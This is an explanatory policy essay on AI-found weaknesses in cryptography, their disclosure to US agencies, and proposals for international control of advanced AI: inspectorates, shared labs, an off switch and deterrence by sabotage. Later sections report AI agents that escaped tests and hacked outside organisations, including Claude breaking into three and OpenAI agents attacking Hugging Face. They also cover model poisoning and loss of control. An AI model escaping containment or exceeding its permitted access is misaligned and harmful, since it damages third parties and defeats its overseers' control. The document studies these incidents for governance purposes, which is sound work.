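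### Who heard, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government about the weaknesses, but nobody outside can check this because they won't say when they discovered them. The National Security Agency (NSA) then briefed its British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

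Some large technology firms also heard something about the weaknesses before the public did, though it isn't clear whether they heard before or after Britain. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," Prince wrote, as quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had reportedly been briefed too, and the firms wanted the government to tell them more. Together they run much of the internet's infrastructure, so they will have to do much of the replacement work, apparently without a full account of the problem.

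The public learned of the discoveries on December 2 from government notices that didn't name the companies. The Financial Times identified the companies the next day, and they confirmed it on December 5. Meanwhile, cybersecurity shares rose and cryptocurrency prices swung sharply, according to Sabah. Bitcoin owners use elliptic curve signatures to prove that coins are theirs, so a weakness in those signatures could let a thief spend other people's coins. Anyone briefed before December 2 therefore had information that could move markets, which is a good reason to warn the public soon after any private briefing.

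### Two notices on one day

The NSA took part in both notices the government published on December 2, which differ a lot in tone. In its own advisory, the agency told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems carry intelligence, military commands and classified data. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and wanted operators to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once.

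The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA wrote the other notice for a general audience. In it, the three agencies concluded that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* described this notice as "more anodyne". Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly backed the call to upgrade.

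The difference is mostly sensible. Intelligence services collect encrypted messages that they can't yet read and store them until they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". An informant's name may still be sensitive in ten years, when a stolen card number would be worthless, so people who guard state secrets have to worry about attacks that don't exist yet. Even so, the reassurance about an "immediate and widespread" threat is narrow, because it doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one in several years.

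The companies' plans are probably a better guide to how serious the problem is, because the companies know the details. Both had expected to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The US government had already moved its deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

### The request to stop looking

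The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP article in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*. The Financial Times described a milder request, for a pause or, failing that, for only small teams working closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions.

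Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention the request in their statement, but they argued against stopping. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. AFP took this to mean the tests are continuing.

Two companies found encryption weaknesses separately in the same few months, so a third developer, possibly a Chinese one, may well find some too. Something similar happened in October with PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, which another firm, Wiz, found separately.

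But the argument shows only that a pause wouldn't prevent discovery forever. Replacing the world's cryptography will take years, so even one more year before an adversary finds an attack would be valuable. Research can also shorten that time, because adversaries can steal the results. A written description of an attack may be only a few pages long, which makes it much easier to steal than a terabyte of model weights, and neither company can keep out the most capable state hackers.

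The milder request addresses much of this, because the research would continue but fewer people would know the results. OpenAI has already partly done this. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop asking the company's models cryptography questions, since a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He let a restricted group continue the work. It isn't known whether he did this because of the NSA.

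A drawback of close coordination with the NSA is that the agency would hear about each new weakness first, and everyone else would depend on what it chose to share.

### Governments that were not told first

Because Britain had been briefed, its officials could speak with some authority. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use. He said it fell broadly within the scenarios his agency had considered, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He kept Britain's deadlines of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. He could also tell the public that their bank accounts were safe and that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

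Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommended a rapid switch to quantum-safe cryptography on December 3. Deutschlandfunk's *Computersicherheit* (2026) reports that the agency cited recent publications by AI companies and US agencies, so one of America's main allies seems to have been working from the same announcements as everybody else. FinanzNachrichten's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the BSI said it couldn't rule out that AI would generate results, published or unpublished, that endanger cryptographic methods. That is reasonable, but an agency that knew what had been found could have said something more useful.

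The European Commission said it shared the American concerns. It kept its end-of-2030 target for critical infrastructure, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised that everything would be ready in time, according to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. He had little basis for that promise if Politico's reporting is right. Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"* relays Politico's account that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. In the same article, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asked whether anyone outside would ever see the algorithms, and expected Europe to learn the essential facts late.

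Europe had already tried to rely less on the United States for information about ordinary software flaws. According to the Financial Times' *EU to 'step up' on cyber security*, the world's main public catalogue of these flaws relies on US government funding, which nearly lapsed in April 2025, and the EU opened its own database soon afterwards. But that database can list only flaws that somebody has disclosed.

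### Why the companies needed a government

Anthropic could report most of Mythos's findings to the software's maintainers, who could write a patch. The mathematical problem that an encryption method relies on has no maintainer to patch it, and thousands of products may depend on it. Some of those products have the vulnerable part built into their hardware, so their owners have to buy new devices. If the companies had published the details, attackers could have started work at once while defenders waited years for replacements.

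A government can organise that replacement much better than two AI companies can. It can order its own agencies to migrate and refuse to buy equipment that isn't ready. The US government is also bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA's mathematicians are unusually well qualified to check whether a claimed weakness is real, and people are more likely to believe a warning from the agency than one from a company that has just sold shares to the public. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its main rival called the company's warnings marketing.

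So the companies were right to tell the US government. It is harder to defend telling only the US government and letting it choose which other countries to inform.

### An agency that protects codes and breaks them

The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. A weakness in cryptography used worldwide threatens the first job but could help with the second. CBS News notes that American agencies harvest encrypted data too.

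The advisory of December 2 suggests that defence came first this time, because anyone who follows the advice becomes harder to spy on. But new encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. The NSA could sincerely urge everyone to upgrade and still use the weakness on its archive of intercepted messages. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and if the attacks are still impractical, it can't yet. A foreign government has no way to check whether the NSA has used the weakness or whether the attacks are practical, or to find out which of its old secrets might be exposed.

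In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US encryption standard discovered a powerful method for attacking ciphers in general. The NSA already knew of the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM strengthened its own cipher against the method and said nothing. This better protected users of the American standard, but other designers kept inventing ciphers that the method could break until academics rediscovered it around 1990. Such a secret is unlikely to last sixteen years now that several companies have AI that can do the mathematics.

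### What the rules for software flaws offer

By convention, security researchers who find a software flaw report it privately to the maker and set a deadline, often 90 days. After that they publish the flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Researchers adopted the deadline because makers used to ignore private reports.

American agencies that discover a flaw follow a different procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from about ten agencies, including the NSA and the Commerce Department, decide whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The rules favour disclosure, and officials must reconsider any secret flaw every year.

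This is better than leaving the choice to the spies alone, but it has failed badly. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its attack tool. Hackers published the tool in April 2017. A month later, it helped malicious software called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers that didn't have Microsoft's patch installed, including many in British hospitals.

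The procedure also fits the December findings poorly, because there is no single maker to tell and all the officials who would weigh foreign users' interests work for the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't say in their statement whether any such review had taken place. The companies provide one check that the process lacks, because they also know the weaknesses and could publish them if the government stalled. But the government switched off Anthropic's best models by letter in June, so both companies would be reluctant to do this.

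A deadline would help here as well, though 90 days is far too short for replacing cryptography. The companies could commit to naming the affected algorithms by a fixed date, and to publishing the methods only when most of the important systems have migrated. Naming the algorithms would give attackers a hint, but probably a small one, since Prince has already told the world to suspect the two most common families. Knowing the names would help a hospital or a small bank decide which systems to replace first.

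The companies could also have briefed a few allied cybersecurity agencies at the same time as the NSA, or asked independent cryptographers to check the findings in confidence. Each extra person told would have increased the risk of a leak. But only days earlier, outside experts who didn't belong to any government's intelligence service had assessed Anthropic's lattice results and could say publicly how serious they were.

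## Proposals for international control among rival states

Most American allies learned of the encryption weaknesses from public notices, and China presumably did too. Yet an agreement to control the most powerful AI could hardly work without China, whose developers Amodei estimates are at most a year behind American ones. Pessimists doubt that such an agreement is possible because they think each state would rather own a decisive system than share control of it. Whether they are right depends on how much a state expects to gain from being first and whether it could detect cheating by its rivals.

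### The race as a game

Suppose states A and B each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first and higher numbers better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a state that restrains itself alone gets the worst score. So each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability $p$, A's average score is $3p$ from restraint and $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$ from racing, which makes restraint better only if $p$ is above one half. Two governments that both want mutual restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

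Verification reduces the amount of trust they need. Suppose inspectors have a chance $d$ of catching a secret race early enough for the other state to resume its own programme, which turns the outcome into an ordinary race worth 1 to each. Restraining alone then scores $d$ instead of 0, and racing alone scores $2-d$ instead of 2. A should restrain itself if

$$p > \frac{1-d}{2}$$

With an 80% chance of detection, A needs to be only 10% confident in B, because misplaced trust no longer costs it much.

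Suppose A believes that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the world for good, so that racing alone scores 10 instead of 2. Without inspectors, A should race even if it is certain that B won't. With inspectors, cheating while B complies scores $d + 10(1-d)$ on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint only if $d$ is above 78%. If racing alone scores 100, inspectors would have to catch 98% of cheats in time, which no inspectors could guarantee. The more a state thinks it would gain by being the only one to own the system, the better the inspectors have to be, and beyond some point no agreement can hold.

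It is therefore crucial what the American and Chinese governments think they would gain by winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see no clear sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which it wouldn't do if it fully believed Trump's slogan. This is mildly encouraging, though a state racing in secret would look much the same in public.

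### Who would own, inspect and exclude

There are four main designs for keeping such a race under control:

| Design | Who owns the most capable AI | Who inspects | Who can be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | The companies that build it | An international agency, partly through national regulators | States without approved regulation, which could lose access to chips |
| Shared laboratory or allied partnership | The members jointly | The members, from inside the project | Any state the members don't admit |
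| Halt with an "off switch" | Nobody may build superintelligence | The states in the agreement, mainly by tracking chips | Nobody is exempt, and refusers face enforcement |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state or its companies | Rival intelligence services | States too weak to spy on the leaders or sabotage them |

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an international inspectorate for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence, and each country would still decide what an AI may say. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make the scheme workable. They thought stopping superintelligence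 altogether would be risky and difficult, because it would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

They didn't explain why a reluctant state would admit the inspectors. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) in which an international agency would certify each country's own AI regulation, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. The threat of losing access to chips is strong because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies in the world, whereas the nuclear goods that states already control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

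Belfield also describes a way to inspect a data centre without learning the details of its work. Auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

The threshold is a harder problem. Regulators have commonly used $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training, and Belfield expects them to raise this figure over time so that it covers only a few systems. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous models would have to fall, and the agency would have to inspect many more data centres. Belfield concedes that his designs become much less attractive if algorithms improve significantly or developers learn to spread training across many sites.

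The threat to withhold chips is also weakest against China, the country the agency would most need to include. China is already under American export controls, and Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus there that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

A shared laboratory would replace competing projects. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would begin with a pilot project, gradually absorb the members' other frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks it could be more legitimate and secure than a project run by large technology companies or by one country. Members could easily verify what the others were doing, because their staff would work on the same system. But China would still be outside and face a bigger opponent, so the race wouldn't end. An allied project would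 be fairer to Britain or Japan than an American one, but it would concentrate power much as a national project would.

A laboratory that included China would come closer to doing so. Like the Authority in the Baruch Plan, it would make cheating easier to recognise, because any frontier project outside it would be a violation. But a member state could leave with a copy of the weights and everything its scientists had learned, while a state that left a shared uranium plant would leave most of the machinery behind.

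MIRI's technical governance team wants states to halt dangerous AI development. Its report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares a halt with an American national project, light regulation and mutual sabotage, and concludes that only a halt keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptable. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 recommends first building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. States would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of algorithms that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steer key researchers towards safer work. They could use the switch after a serious accident, or earlier if they chose, and extend a short pause into a long one. Work on narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue.

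A government can agree to build the off switch without agreeing to use it, which is a political advantage. MIRI thinks it "seems uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. That's optimistic, because a government that wants to race would see the switch as a step toward a halt. A halt also deals with ownership more cleanly than the other designs, since no company or government could own a superintelligence. But a secret project would have no competitors once everybody else had stopped, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the agreement worked better. MIRI concedes that keeping track of chips will become much less promising if more companies learn to make chips before states act.

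### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Deterrence needs no treaty, at least in its simplest form. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reason roughly as follows:

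1. A state learns that its rival is close to building a vastly more powerful AI.
2. If the rival loses control of the AI, the state may not survive. If the rival keeps control, it can use the AI against the state, which may not survive that either.
3. The state therefore prefers to disable the project before the rival finishes it. It could start with cyberattacks or by corrupting the model, and in the extreme case destroy data centres or chip factories.
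4. The rival expects this, so it keeps its own project below the level that would provoke an attack.
5. The standoff lasts as long as each side can see what the other is doing and is able to stop it.

In the game, sabotage serves the same purpose as verification by reducing the benefit of racing alone. The argument also counts against a national project to reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that such a project would end in extreme escalation, because Beijing would treat even a failed American attempt to monopolise superintelligence as a severe provocation.

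*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are not very reassuring, because in each case the attacker was already at war with its target or much stronger than it. North Korea still built a nuclear arsenal, and Germany turned out not to have been close to a bomb.

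Critics have mostly attacked the conditions in the last step. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model, and a breakthrough in algorithms might need no new building. Spies could supply some of the missing information, since even the best American developers can't keep out the most capable state hackers. But if a developer stopped China from stealing its weights, China could no longer check the developer's progress and would have to guess.

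Deterrence also needs a clear line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that there must be a level of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the line is too low, states will attack each other's ordinary software industries, and if it is too high, they will attack too late. There may be no particular day on which a rival could say that recursive self-improvement, a seemingly natural place for the line, had begun. Companies are already using AI to build their next models, and the human share of that work is shrinking gradually.

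Another danger is that a state carries out its threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. One who doesn't may build the forbidden system, or mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. They add that a race is likely to cause escalation too, so this risk is not a decisive objection to deterrence. They expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide.

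A state might also decide not to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, and they think the temptation to attack would be strongest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. So the threat may fail to deter ordinary progress, where a state would most need it to work, and become credible only in an emergency, when it is most dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt that the scheme would succeed.

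In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that if states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, it's better to have agreed limits and ways to prevent misunderstandings. This is a good defence of MAIM as a forecast, but as a method of control, MAIM would work much better with inspectors. MIRI notes that states could agree to give each other access for monitoring, as they did in the START nuclear treaties, and to limit their AI infrastructure, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. But states that could agree on this would be close to having an inspectorate, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

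### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States rejects every design that needs a treaty. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and won't allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

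When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the Trump administration and the Chinese government set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their parallel statements used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". Neither statement specifies what counts as an incident or who answers when the other side reports one, according to experts cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

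The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. But the channel would have to connect the right people. At a 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

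In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The only source for this is Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The United States still restricts China's access to the best chips.

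China presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation on AI. Xi told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi said in July that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", and that he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. China also signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South. However, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) complain that their government hasn't said publicly what it wants from the dialogue with Washington.

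Open weights answer the complaint about ownership, because a country that downloads a Chinese model has its own copy, which Washington can't switch off as it did Fable 5. But they also make control harder, because inspectors could act only before a developer published the weights. If China accepted international inspection of its strongest models, it might have to stop giving them away, and they would then lose much of their appeal to its partners.

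Britain has made the most concrete proposal. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

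The compact resembles a light version of the inspectorate. Companies would keep owning their models, and Burnham hasn't proposed penalties or a way to exclude anyone. He based the proposal on a letter from the institute, which said it was highly uncertain but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also admitted the world can't wait to act until the summit, which is a year away.

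The G20's record suggests that leaders will sign agreements on AI, but not that they will accept binding ones. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI governance never use the language of competition or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that cooperation can survive elsewhere in a divided world. The evidence is weak, because the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips during that period, and the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 are non-binding. The group also works by consensus, so a single government can weaken the text, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that the United States might do so.

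The European Union, unlike Britain, has an AI law. The AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they built them. Its Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

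According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against the two companies under this law in December or January. The proceedings would concern AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access, and Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. The Commission has asked both developers how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how they have changed their risk assessments since. It received their answers on November 24 and says officially only that it is studying them.

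The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already dispute how far the law reaches. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers dangerous models until release, the EU cannot regulate a model that an American developer keeps for itself, and a superintelligence could do harm before anybody sold it.

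Even a successful case would give Europe limited influence. It can fine a developer or restrict its access to the European market, but it can't compel the developer to share a model, as it learned with Mythos. Trump also accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a fine meant to enforce safety could lead to a trade dispute.

### What a shared fear of losing control could support

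Rendall and colleagues think rival states have at least one common interest, because no state gains if another loses control of superintelligence. They conclude that states should share what they learn about alignment, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were also safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't launch a missile.

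The claim is convincing for superintelligence. An AI that escaped Chinese control and could outthink everyone wouldn't stay within China's borders. Unlike most agreements, sharing a solution requires only one state to act. That state can publish it without its rivals' consent, and any government that wants to keep control of its own AI has a reason to use it.

The claim is much weaker for smaller failures. OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a rival that kept going gained two weeks. A state that spotted a flaw in its rival's safeguards might keep quiet and hope for an accident that was damaging but not fatal. Deterrence by sabotage even depends on states causing such accidents. The proposed methods include poisoning a rival's model, and a state that poisoned a very capable one might cause the loss of control that everybody fears.

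It's also uncertain how much the danger would restrain a state that understood it. Return to the game, and suppose that racing alone scores 10 if the state keeps control of its AI and −20 if it doesn't. With a probability $q$ of losing control, the average score is

$$10(1-q) - 20q = 10 - 30q$$

The expected payoff from racing falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once the risk $q$ is above about 23%, so a government that put the risk at 15% would still race. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, just as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

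Sharing alignment research can make racing more attractive. If it cut the risk from 30% to 10%, the average score from racing alone would rise from 1 to 7, and a state that had preferred restraint would now prefer to race. Permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons, had less of this effect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Alignment makes an AI do what its owner wants, which is most of what an army would want from it. States should probably share the research anyway, since a race may happen regardless and a safer one is better for everyone, but they shouldn't expect sharing to slow the race.

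The shared interest is strong enough to support steps that would do a state little harm even if its rival cheated. These include the incident channel, common methods for testing AI models, warnings about newly discovered ways that AI deceives its developers, and help in keeping model weights away from terrorists. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety. None of this requires either government to trust the other much or to give up its lead.

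A halt or a shared laboratory would require far more of each state, because one that complied while its rival cheated could lose everything. Fear of losing control of AI can't sustain such an agreement by itself, because China and the United States would each have reason to fear a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed its owners in the other country. A treaty that kept AI under its developers' control but let one country own the result would still leave the other with a motive for sabotage.
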